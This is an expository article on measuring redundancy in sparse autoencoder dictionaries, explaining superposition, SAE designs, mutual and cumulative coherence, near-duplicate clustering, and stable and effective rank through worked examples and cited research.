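# Stable rank, effective rank and coherence as measures of redundancy in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

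## Sparse autoencoders, decoder dictionaries and the meanings of redundancy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one to write each activation as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large learned collection, called a dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks represent and compute, hope that single atoms will match single recognisable concepts, since the network's own neurons mostly do not. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts to check a dictionary against, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, some of it geometric. Stable rank, effective rank and mutual coherence are numbers that summarise how the atoms lie relative to one another. They come from linear algebra and compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements), and researchers read them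 as signs of whether a dictionary is diverse or repeats itself.

### More concepts than dimensions

An activation is the list of *d* numbers that a layer's *d* neurons compute for one piece of input, such as a word fragment or an image patch. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of tracking one concept each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one explanation, called superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction in the *d*-dimensional space, and the directions overlap so that more than *d* of them fit.

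Their opening example compresses five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When all five concepts were usually present, the trained model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more concepts than dimensions causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present. Rare concepts are seldom present together, so interference falls as they get rarer. High dimension also helps, because the number of vectors that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension *d*, while only *d* can be exactly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues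 say it is unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

If superposition occurs, principal component analysis and related methods can't recover all the concepts. They return at most *d* directions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Recovering more than *d* concepts takes an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more atoms than dimensions. But when the atoms outnumber the dimensions and span the space, there are infinitely many ways to write any given activation as a weighted sum of them. SAEs choose among these by sparsity, preferring sums that use few atoms.

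In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) reduce the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders to three conditions: the atoms far outnumber the dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms stays below some small bound, and only a few atoms contribute to any one activation. The second condition limits mutual coherence, so a dictionary with high coherence does not fit the hypothesis. Either training went wrong, or the network does not store its concepts in the way the hypothesis assumes.

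### Encoder, decoder and loss

The basic SAE has two halves. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use as their baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into $m$ coefficients:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

The vector $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Each of the $m$ rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ scores the shifted activation, the bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ raises or lowers the bar, and the ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of atoms $D_1, \dots, D_m$, each a vector of $d$ numbers:

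$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i D_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher sets $\lambda$ to balance the two. Atoms normally have length 1. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without setting more coefficients to zero, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

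An atom and its encoder unit make up a feature. The encoder unit determines when the feature is active and how strongly, and the atom determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Much of the literature also uses "feature" for whatever the network itself represents, but "concept" is a safer word for that, because whether the learned features match the concepts is disputed. The number of features active on one input is *k*. Some designs fix *k* and others only control its average.

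The main designs differ in how they decide which coefficients stay nonzero. The ReLU design, described above, penalizes the sum of the coefficients. TopK, which Gao and colleagues scaled up from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch, so inputs can use different numbers of features as long as the average is *k*. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the earliest atoms have to reconstruct the activation on their own as well as together with the later ones. The matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues repeatedly picks the atom that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracts that atom's contribution.

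These designs all output a weighted sum of atoms, so each has a dictionary of *m* vectors to which the same geometric measures apply.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four designs at 16,384 and 65,536 atoms, with *k* set to 80 or 160 in the three designs that have such a target. In those three, between about one in eight hundred and one in a hundred atoms are active on a typical input. Vision dictionaries can be smaller. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) mostly used five atoms per dimension, or 3,840 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations of the image model DINOv2. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger dictionary, with 16 million atoms, on activations from GPT-4.

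### The dictionary as a matrix

The atoms are the columns of the decoder matrix *D*, which has *d* rows and *m* columns. Two standard constructions describe its geometry.

The Gram matrix, $G = D^\top D$, is the *m* by *m* table of inner products between atoms. For atoms of length 1, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the cosine of the angle between atoms *i* and *j*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The diagonal entries are therefore all 1. Ideally the other entries would all be 0, but this is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary because at most *d* atoms can be mutually perpendicular. The Gram matrix of an overcomplete dictionary also has no inverse, which Elhage and colleagues use as their test for superposition in a linear representation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the corresponding matrix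 in toy models as a map of interference, with a strong diagonal and faint entries elsewhere when the packing is loose, and substantial off-diagonal entries when it is tight.

In the toy model's pentagon, neighbouring atoms have cosine 0.31 and the other pairs have cosine −0.81. Ten pairs are easy to inspect directly, but a dictionary of 65,536 atoms has about two billion, so researchers use summary numbers. Mutual coherence, the crudest of these, is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms.

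The Gram matrix compares atoms in pairs, while the singular values describe all the atoms together. For *m* atoms of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the sum of the squared cosines between the atoms and a given direction measures how strongly the atoms as a whole line up with that direction. The first singular value is the square root of the largest such sum over all directions. The second is found the same way among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are *d* singular values, some of which may be zero. Their squares always add up to *m*, so the singular values show how this fixed total is divided among the *d* directions.

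The pentagon's five units of stretch split evenly, with 2.5 along each of the two dimensions, so both singular values are about 1.58. If four of the five atoms pointed east and the fifth pointed north, the split would be 4 and 1, and the singular values would be 2 and 1. Stable rank and effective rank each summarize the singular values as a single number, which is roughly the number of directions that the atoms substantially fill. The nonzero squared singular values are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so all three measures can be computed from that matrix. Coherence is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, while the two ranks depend on all the entries.

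### Four things called redundancy

In linear algebra, any set of more than *d* vectors in *d* dimensions is redundant, because some of them are combinations of the others. SAE dictionaries have this surplus by design, but a wide dictionary has not necessarily found many concepts. The researcher chooses the dictionary size *m* before training, and Shi and colleagues stress that this choice is separate from the unknown number of concepts in the network. They cite a warning in the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that many of its features probably overlap and that 30 million features would not establish 30 million concepts.

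A more worrying kind of redundancy is a pair of atoms that point in nearly the same direction. Fel and colleagues interpret high coherence as a sign that several atoms encode almost identical features, which makes the dictionary less efficient. But cosine similarity only compares the atoms' directions, and a feature's function also depends on when it is active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe features that share a direction but have different encoders and respond to different inputs, a pattern they call feature sharding. Their example is a dictionary with no general feature for colour, only several that write the same colour direction in different contexts. They consider this a defect because an explanation of the network's behaviour would then point to the context when the cause was colour, though it might not matter to someone who cared only about reconstruction.

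Two features fully duplicate each other if they are active on the same inputs and contribute the same thing to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang argue that training already discourages features from being active on the same inputs. Two features with the same encoder weights respond to the same inputs with the same strength, so a single feature whose atom is the sum of their atoms could replace them, with the same reconstruction and a smaller sparsity penalty. The argument is sound for TopK, since the merger frees one of the *k* places. It fails for the ReLU design with atoms of length 1 when the two atoms are parallel, because the merged feature then needs a coefficient twice as large and the penalty is unchanged. The sparsity term in the ReLU loss therefore does not discourage perfect duplicates.

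A dictionary can also contain dead atoms, which no input ever uses. Gao and colleagues counted an atom as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens (word fragments), and found that up to 90% of a dictionary was dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, partly by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding a loss term that trains dead atoms on the remaining error. An earlier dictionary they cite had 34 million atoms, of which only 12 million were alive. Coherence, stable rank and effective rank can miss this waste completely, because a dead atom is still a column of *D* and counts in all three measures as much as the most active atom.

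That limitation is general, because the measures depend only on *D*. Replacing the encoder or running the SAE on different texts could entirely change which atoms are dead and which features are active together, but all three measures would stay the same. They directly address only one sort of redundancy, near-parallel atoms, and can reveal something about function or disuse only through some further link. Such links may exist. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, synthetic data built from closely aligned directions could leave over 95% of a dictionary dead, but a link of that kind needs its own evidence.

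Good reconstruction does not rule out redundancy either. Gao and colleagues mention a limiting case in which an infinitely wide dictionary, using one atom per input, could reconstruct everything perfectly because its atoms are packed densely in every direction. Such a dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Its neighbouring atoms would be nearly parallel, and all of them could be in use.

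Researchers disagree about whether stable rank and effective rank should be high or low. Fel and colleagues treat low values as better, reasoning that a dictionary confined to fewer directions has more structure, such as hierarchy among its concepts. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) treats high values as better because they suggest more diverse concepts. Fel and colleagues also want low coherence for the sake of diversity, which conflicts somewhat with their preference for low rank. It is therefore unclear whether a dictionary that scores badly on these measures has wasted any capacity.

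## Mutual coherence and other measures of similarity between atoms

Mutual coherence comes from signal processing, where a low value has a definite use: it guarantees that a sufficiently sparse description of a signal is the only one that sparse. The definition is

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|\langle D_i, D_j\rangle|}{\lVert D_i\rVert_2 \, \lVert D_j\rVert_2}$$

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) divides by the atoms' lengths, so the definition works for atoms of any length.

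Five atoms in three dimensions are enough to show how coherence and its alternatives behave. Suppose atoms 1 to 4 lie in one plane, at angles of 0°, 30°, 70° and 160°, and atom 5 is perpendicular to that plane. To two decimals, the Gram matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.87 & 0.34 & -0.94 & 0 \\ 0.87 & 1 & 0.77 & -0.64 & 0 \\ 0.34 & 0.77 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.94 & -0.64 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

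The coherence is 0.94, the largest absolute entry off the diagonal. It comes from atoms 1 and 4, which point in almost opposite directions.

### From spikes and sinusoids to autoencoders

In *Greed is Good*, Tropp (2004) credits Mallat and Zhang with introducing coherence as a heuristic for matching pursuit, the algorithm that the matching pursuit SAE uses. Donoho and Huo (2001) proved the first theorems in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*. They asked whether a signal of *N* samples, made by adding spikes and sinusoids, is enough to determine which spikes and sinusoids were used. In general it isn't, because the *N* spikes can produce any signal by themselves, and so can the *N* sinusoids. But the inner product of each spike with each sinusoid is only $1/\sqrt{N}$ in absolute value, so a sum of a few spikes is a poor approximation to a sum of a few sinusoids.

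Donoho and Huo proved a result for any dictionary that joins two orthonormal bases, each a full set of *d* mutually perpendicular atoms of length 1. If a signal is a sum of *k* atoms and $k < (1 + 1/\mu)/2$, then Basis Pursuit finds those atoms. Basis Pursuit chooses, among all exact descriptions of the signal, the one whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute value. For a signal of 1,024 samples, the coherence $\mu$ of spikes and sinusoids is 1/32, so the result applies to sums of up to 16 atoms.

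Elad and Bruckstein (2002) improved the bound for pairs of bases in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*. Donoho and Elad (2003) then extended the theory to dictionaries of any form in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. SAEs require this general version because their training does not make the atoms fall into orthonormal bases.

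In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey used coherence to analyse an autoencoder. They called it a "naive measure" because it compares atoms only in pairs, and they wanted to exclude any atom that a few others could replace. Suppose one atom is an equal mixture of sixteen mutually perpendicular atoms. Its cosine with each of them is 0.25, so the coherence of all seventeen is only 0.25, even though the sixteen reproduce the seventeenth exactly.

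### Why low coherence makes a sparse code unique

A code is the list of coefficients that describes one activation. If two equally sparse codes rebuild the same activation, they give two explanations of it in terms of different features, and the activation itself can't settle which is right. The general form of the guarantee excludes this: if a code rebuilds the activation exactly with *k* non-zero entries, and

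$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then every other exact code has more non-zero entries. This is a surprisingly strong conclusion. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, and the obvious method is to try every small subset of atoms. Under the guarantee, counting the non-zero entries of a code is enough to show that no sparser one exists.

The proof uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ rebuild the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the atoms with non-zero weight in $z - z'$ are linearly dependent, and their number is at least the spark. The two codes together therefore have at least that many non-zero entries. If one code has fewer than half the spark in non-zero entries, the other has more than half.

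It remains to show that low coherence makes the spark large. Suppose *s* atoms of length 1 are dependent, so that $c_1 D_1 + \dots + c_s D_s = 0$, and number them so that $c_1$ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of both sides with $D_1$ gives

$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{j=2}^{s} c_j \langle D_1, D_j\rangle\Big| \le (s-1)\,\mu\,|c_1|$$

Dividing by $|c_1|$ gives $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$, so the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. The bound on *k* is half of this value. Tropp presents Donoho and Elad's version of this step, which derives the same inequality from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.

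With a coherence of 0.56, the bound is (1 + 1.79)/2, or 1.39, so the guarantee covers only activations with a single active feature. Covering two active features would require a coherence below 1/3, and covering *k* would require one below $1/(2k-1)$. For 80 active features that is 1/159, or about 0.006. SAE dictionaries can't come close to this. Fel and colleagues used 3,840 atoms in 768 dimensions for DINOv2, and the Welch bound shows that no dictionary of that shape can have a coherence below about 0.03. A dictionary that reached this limit would extend the guarantee to only 15 active features.

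However, a code outside the guarantee may still be unique. Bruckstein and colleagues give the example of a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers. If it has *d* rows, then with probability 1 no *d* of its columns are linearly dependent, so its spark is *d* + 1. In 768 dimensions, every code with up to 384 non-zero entries is then the unique sparsest one. That limit is over twenty times the highest that coherence could guarantee for 3,840 atoms. High coherence is therefore not evidence that codes are ambiguous unless it reaches 1, which means that two atoms are exactly parallel or opposite.

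This uniqueness can be fragile. A dictionary with the largest possible spark can contain two atoms with cosine 0.999, and a tiny error in the activation would be enough to make one look like the other. Low coherence protects against that too. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) proved that when coherence is low and the ideal code is sparse enough, some algorithms recover the code with an error at most proportional to the noise. This result is closer to the SAE setting, because SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, but it also requires much sparser codes than SAEs normally use.

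### An ideal solver and a learned encoder

The uniqueness guarantee concerns which codes exist and does not ensure that an SAE's encoder will find them. Basis Pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE's encoder usually computes the coefficients in a single pass.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* includes a theorem about such a one-pass encoder. It assumes that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each atom's score is its inner product with the activation. Suppose *k* atoms are truly present, with positive coefficients between $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$. Interference from the others can lower the score of a true atom, but only to $z_{\min} - k\mu z_{\max}$. An absent atom can score at most $k\mu z_{\max}$. Keeping the *k* highest scores therefore selects the right atoms if

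$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}}$$

With 80 equally strong features, coherence must not exceed 1/160, which is close to the earlier limit. If the strongest feature is ten times as strong as the weakest, the limit falls to 1/1600. Uneven coefficients do not affect uniqueness, but they make it harder for a one-pass encoder to identify the active features.

Makhzani and Frey also reason in the other direction. Because their trained autoencoder reconstructs its inputs well, they infer that its encoder finds the right atoms and that the dictionary must be incoherent. Neither inference is safe, because an encoder can reconstruct an input well with the wrong atoms, and it can find the right ones in a dictionary that fails the theorem's condition. Their paper also omits the factor of one half from the uniqueness bound. At a coherence of 0.56, the bound would then be 2.79, which would wrongly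 extend the guarantee to two active features.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that an SAE's encoder can be much less accurate than its dictionary. They built synthetic activations from 3,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 60 active on average, and trained SAEs to recover the atoms. A ReLU SAE nearly did so, with an average cosine of 0.983 between matched learned and true atoms, but its coefficients had an average correlation of only 0.833 with the true values. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary and solved for each input's coefficients separately, the correlation rose to 0.975, so the one-pass encoder had caused much of the error. The experiment also shows that the guarantee is conservative. Even with the lowest possible coherence for a dictionary of this shape, it would cover at most 16 active features, but the solver did well with about 60.

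### One pair among millions

A dictionary of 3,840 atoms has about 7.4 million pairs, but its coherence depends only on the most similar pair. If the atoms are all nearly perpendicular, replacing one with a copy of another raises coherence to 1. Replacing half the dictionary with copies of the other half also raises it to 1, although this removes 1,920 distinct atoms rather than one. Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument" for this reason and warns that it can mislead when most of the similarities are tiny.

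Coherence also depends on the size of the dictionary. Adding atoms to a dictionary can never lower its coherence, because the existing pairs remain. A larger dictionary trained separately may have lower coherence, but it has more pairs and so more chances of containing two very similar atoms. Coherence also tends to rise with the number of atoms when the atoms are random. Higher coherence in a wider SAE is therefore weak evidence that its atoms are more redundant.

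### Opposite atoms

Mutual coherence uses absolute values, so it treats opposite atoms as the same. This makes sense in signal processing, where coefficients can be negative, because a coefficient of 2 on one atom has the same effect as −2 on its opposite. In most SAEs the coefficients can't be negative, so an atom can't replace its opposite, and the two may represent different concepts.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stored four concepts in a plane as two pairs of opposite directions. Coherence uses the absolute value of the similarity between atoms, so it is 1 here, and the guarantee of a unique sparsest code doesn't cover even one active feature. But if coefficients can't be negative, every point in the plane has exactly one sparsest code, because each point lies either on one of the four directions or between two neighbouring ones. Without the absolute value, the largest similarity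 between these atoms is 0. Opposite atoms can still interfere, since their contributions cancel if both concepts are present, but neither makes the other redundant.

The choice should therefore depend on the SAE's design. One of the SAEs that Choi and colleagues test, called iSAE, keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so an atom and its opposite would be duplicates. Their own method has non-negative coefficients, and they use the signed cosine to look for atoms that are too similar. They use the absolute cosine when matching dictionaries from different training runs. Fel and colleagues also let opposite atoms match when they measure stability. In the five-atom example, the largest similarity is 0.94 with the absolute value and 0.87 without it, and the two numbers come from different pairs.

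### Cumulative coherence

Seventeen atoms with a coherence of 0.25 can be linearly dependent because many small similarities add up. Tropp's cumulative coherence, also known as the Babel function, measures this build-up. It is the largest total absolute similarity between one atom and any *r* others:

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{i} \; \max_{\substack{|S| = r \\ i \notin S}} \; \sum_{j \in S} |\langle D_i, D_j\rangle|$$

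Cumulative coherence is the largest total obtained by adding up the *r* largest absolute off-diagonal entries in any one row of the Gram matrix. For *r* = 1 it equals ordinary coherence, and for larger *r* it can't exceed *r* times coherence. In the mixture example, the seventeenth atom has a total similarity of 4 with the other sixteen.

In the five-atom matrix, $\mu_1(1)$ is 0.94 and $\mu_1(2)$ is 1.81, both from the row of atom 1. $\mu_1(3)$ is about 2.3, from the row of atom 2. Atom 1 has the closest single neighbour in absolute terms, but atom 2 is more similar to the other atoms overall.

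Tropp proved that Basis Pursuit and a step-by-step method called Orthogonal Matching Pursuit both recover every sum of *k* atoms if

$$\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$$

At each step, Orthogonal Matching Pursuit selects the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the remaining signal, then refits the coefficients of all selected atoms. It makes an error if it selects an absent atom, meaning one outside the *k* true atoms that make up the signal. The absolute inner products between an absent atom and the *k* true atoms sum to at most $\mu_1(k)$, and those between one true atom and the others sum to at most $\mu_1(k-1)$. Tropp shows that the largest absolute inner product with the remaining signal for an absent atom, divided by the largest for a true atom, is at most $\mu_1(k)/(1 - \mu_1(k-1))$, which is below 1 when $\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$.

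If every pair of atoms has the same similarity, the cumulative condition reduces to the coherence bound. When similarities are uneven, it can cover sums of many more atoms. Tropp's example is an infinite sequence of atoms, each starting one time step after the last and then decaying, with similarity $\beta^{|i-j|}$ between atoms *i* and *j*. For $\beta = 1/5$ the coherence is 0.2, and the coherence bound covers only sums of one or two atoms. But similarity shrinks so quickly with distance that an atom's total similarity to any finite number of other atoms stays below 1/2. The cumulative condition therefore covers sums of any finite number of atoms.

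The five-atom example meets the condition for *k* = 1, where the left-hand side is 0.94, but not for *k* = 2, where it is 2.75. SAE dictionaries also gain little from this condition. For 80 active features, it requires the 80 largest similarities of every atom to average less than 1/159, which is the same limit as before but applied to an average instead of the single largest similarity. Cumulative coherence is also still a maximum over atoms, so a small group of similar atoms can determine its value for a large dictionary.

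### The distribution of similarities and the nearest neighbours

A histogram of all the off-diagonal entries keeps information that the maximum discards. In the five-atom example, five of the ten pairs have similarity 0, and the others have 0.87, 0.77, 0.34, −0.64 and −0.94. The mean absolute similarity is 0.36, but the mean signed similarity is 0.04 because positive and negative values cancel. A signed mean near zero therefore does not show that atoms are nearly perpendicular.

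The average similarity between pairs of atoms is a poor measure of duplication in a large dictionary. If each of 65,536 atoms had exactly one identical twin, half the dictionary would be redundant, but only one in 65,535 pairs would be twins. These pairs would raise the mean absolute similarity by less than 0.00002 and would be hard to see in a histogram without looking specifically at its far right end.

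Recording only each atom's nearest neighbour avoids this dilution. For atom *i*, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \langle D_i, D_j\rangle$$

This gives one number per atom instead of one per pair. In the dictionary of twins, every $s_i$ is 1. If only one pair were identical, two of the 65,536 values would be 1, but coherence would be the same. For the five atoms, the values are 0.87, 0.87, 0.77, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.50. With absolute values, the average is 0.70, mostly because atom 1 is now a close neighbour of atom 4.

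Nearest-neighbour similarity doesn't measure how many similar atoms an atom has, since an atom with one near-duplicate gets the same score as an atom with fifty. It also tends to rise as a dictionary grows, for the same reason that coherence does. Choi and colleagues use a version that depends on the data. For each atom active on an input, they find the most similar atom among the others active on that input. The similarity between two nearly parallel atoms doesn't count if they are never active together, so this version can't be computed from the decoder matrix alone.

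### Counting near-duplicates

Near-duplicate atoms are those whose cosine similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.9 includes only atoms less than 26° apart, while one of 0.6 includes atoms up to 53° apart. Counting near-duplicate pairs can overstate the number of redundant atoms. Ten identical atoms form 45 pairs, but removing nine of the atoms would eliminate all of them.

Counting atoms with at least one neighbour above the threshold avoids the inflation that comes from counting pairs, but it can link atoms that have little in common. At a threshold of 0.7, atom 2 in the example is a near-duplicate of both atom 1 and atom 3. Atoms 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of only 0.34, so it would be a mistake to treat all three as copies of one direction.

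Choi and colleagues object that earlier work by Mudide and colleagues (2025) relied on pairwise similarity at a single threshold, which made the result sensitive to that threshold and didn't identify groups of mutually similar atoms. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Remove dead atoms, which they define as those active on fewer than one in a million inputs.
2. Group the remaining atoms by complete-linkage clustering. Each atom begins as its own cluster, and the procedure keeps merging the two closest clusters, judging closeness by the least similar pair of atoms between them. It stops when that similarity would fall below the threshold, so every pair within a cluster meets the threshold.
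3. Count all the atoms in clusters of two or more.
4. Repeat this for thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and average the four counts.

In the five-atom example, atoms 1 and 2 merge first. Atom 3 can't join them at any of the four thresholds because of its low similarity to atom 1. Using signed cosines and assuming that no atom is dead, the counts are:

| Threshold | Pairs above it | Atoms with a neighbour above it | Atoms in clusters of two or more |
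|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged cluster count is 1.5. It would be 3 with absolute cosines, because atom 4 would pair with atom 1 at every threshold, and atoms 2 and 3 would form a second cluster at the two lower thresholds.

Averaging makes the result depend less on any one threshold, but it also mixes the number of near-duplicates with how close they are. An isolated pair with cosine 0.95 counts at all four thresholds and adds 2 to the average, while an isolated pair with cosine 0.65 counts only at the lowest threshold and adds 0.5. One pair at 0.95 therefore raises the average as much as four pairs at 0.65.

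Choi and colleagues combine this count with the number of dead atoms into a usable atom fraction:

$$\text{usable fraction} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{dead}} + \bar{N}_{\text{dup}}}{m}$$

Here $\bar{N}_{\text{dup}}$ is the averaged cluster count. The example scores 1 − 1.5/5, or 0.70. The formula subtracts every member of a cluster, including the one a researcher would want to keep. The dictionary of 65,536 atoms in identical pairs would therefore have a usable fraction of 0, even though deleting one atom from each pair would leave 32,768 distinct directions.

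## Stable rank and effective rank

Stable rank and effective rank both estimate how many directions a dictionary substantially fills, but they can differ a lot. The five-atom dictionary in three dimensions, whose coherence was 0.94, has a stable rank of 1.74 and an effective rank of 2.91, out of a maximum of 3 for each.

### Why ordinary rank is no help

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which for a dictionary is the number of dimensions its atoms span. If 3,840 atoms in 768 dimensions all lie in the same five-dimensional subspace, their rank is 5. But if rounding errors in the seventh digit push each atom slightly out of the subspace in its own random direction, the rank jumps to 768, although the dictionary has barely changed. According to Fel and colleagues, numerical error makes nearly all dictionaries full rank in practice, so ordinary rank can't distinguish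 between them.

Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call rank ill-posed for this reason. The usual fix is to count only the singular values above some tolerance. Matlab's default tolerance is close to the size of the rounding error, so it removes rounding noise, but a direction whose singular value is a thousandth of the largest still counts as a full dimension. A higher tolerance would exclude that direction, but the rank would then depend on the choice of tolerance. Stable rank and effective rank need no tolerance, because each direction counts according to the size of its singular value.

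### Stable rank

Write the singular values of *D* as $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$. The stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr}(D) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Stable rank comes from work on random matrices. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, asked how many randomly chosen rows are enough to approximate a huge matrix. They proved that the number grows roughly as $r \log r$, where $r$ is the stable rank, however large the matrix is. They used stable rank instead of ordinary rank because they wanted results that would hold under small perturbations.

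For *m* atoms of length 1, the squared singular values add up to *m*, so the stable rank is $m/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. Its inverse is the share of the atoms' total squared length that lies along the top singular direction. If four atoms point east and one points north, that share is four fifths, and the stable rank is 1.25.

A stable rank of 10 means that the strongest direction holds a tenth of the total. The other nine tenths could be spread over nine directions or over 767, so a stable rank of 10 doesn't mean that the atoms fill ten directions.

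Stable rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal. When the singular values decrease quickly, stable rank can be far lower than the ordinary rank. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its rank grows with the number of singular values, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

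Stable rank also depends on the lengths of the atoms. Ipsen and Saibaba consider a matrix with perpendicular columns, all of length 1 except for one longer column. With 768 columns, one of them ten times as long as the rest, the stable rank is 1 + 767/100, or about 8.7. Scaling every column to length 1 would raise it to 768. Coherence would stay at 0, since its definition divides by the lengths. It therefore makes sense to compare the stable ranks of two dictionaries only if both have atoms of length 1, or if the differences in length are part of what the researcher wants to measure.

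### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, had a problem in signal processing. They wanted to adjust the parameters of a matrix until it lost rank, but rank is a whole number, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a quantity that varies continuously. First scale the singular values so that they sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_d}$$

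Then take the exponential of their entropy, with natural logarithms and with any zero value contributing nothing:

$$\mathrm{erank}(D) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Entropy measures how evenly the $p_i$ share their total of 1. If *r* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is $\log r$ and the effective rank is *r*. If the nonzero values are unequal, the effective rank is the number of equal values that would have the same entropy. Del Giudice (2020) likewise describes effective dimensionality in general as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

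Effective rank has the same bounds as stable rank, and both equal the ordinary rank when the non-zero singular values are equal. Rotating the dictionary or multiplying it by a non-zero constant changes neither measure. The two differ when the non-zero singular values are unequal. For the dictionary with four atoms pointing east and one pointing north, the singular values are 2 and 1, so the $p_i$ are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.89, compared with a stable rank of 1.25. For Ipsen and Saibaba's halving sequence, the effective rank approaches 4 as the sequence gets longer, which is three times the limit of the stable rank.

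### Variants and the ceiling

These terms are not used consistently. Rudelson and Vershynin called the stable rank "numerical rank", a term that also refers to the number of singular values above a tolerance. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors call the stable rank "effective rank", so a reported effective rank might not involve entropy.

Even when effective rank is based on entropy, it may not be the entropy of the singular values. Some authors use the squared singular values, which are the same as the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Squaring gives the large values more weight, so the result is lower. An example from Roy and Vetterli shows how much this can matter. Their 4 × 4 matrix has ones on the diagonal and could be the Gram matrix of four atoms in a ring, where neighbours have cosine $\rho$ and opposite atoms have cosine $\rho^2$. For $\rho = 0.5$, the effective rank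 of this matrix is 3.08. But its singular values are the squares of the dictionary's, and the effective rank of the dictionary itself is 3.72.

Roy and Vetterli compute effective rank from the singular values rather than their squares, and justify this with a theorem about random vectors that Campbell proved in 1960. Based on the theorem, they interpret effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions of a random vector whose variance along each direction is proportional to the corresponding singular value. If one instead draws atoms at random from a dictionary, with random signs, the variance along each direction is proportional to the squared singular value, so applying Campbell's theorem to the atoms themselves would support using the squares. Either choice is defensible, but values from the two formulas aren't comparable.

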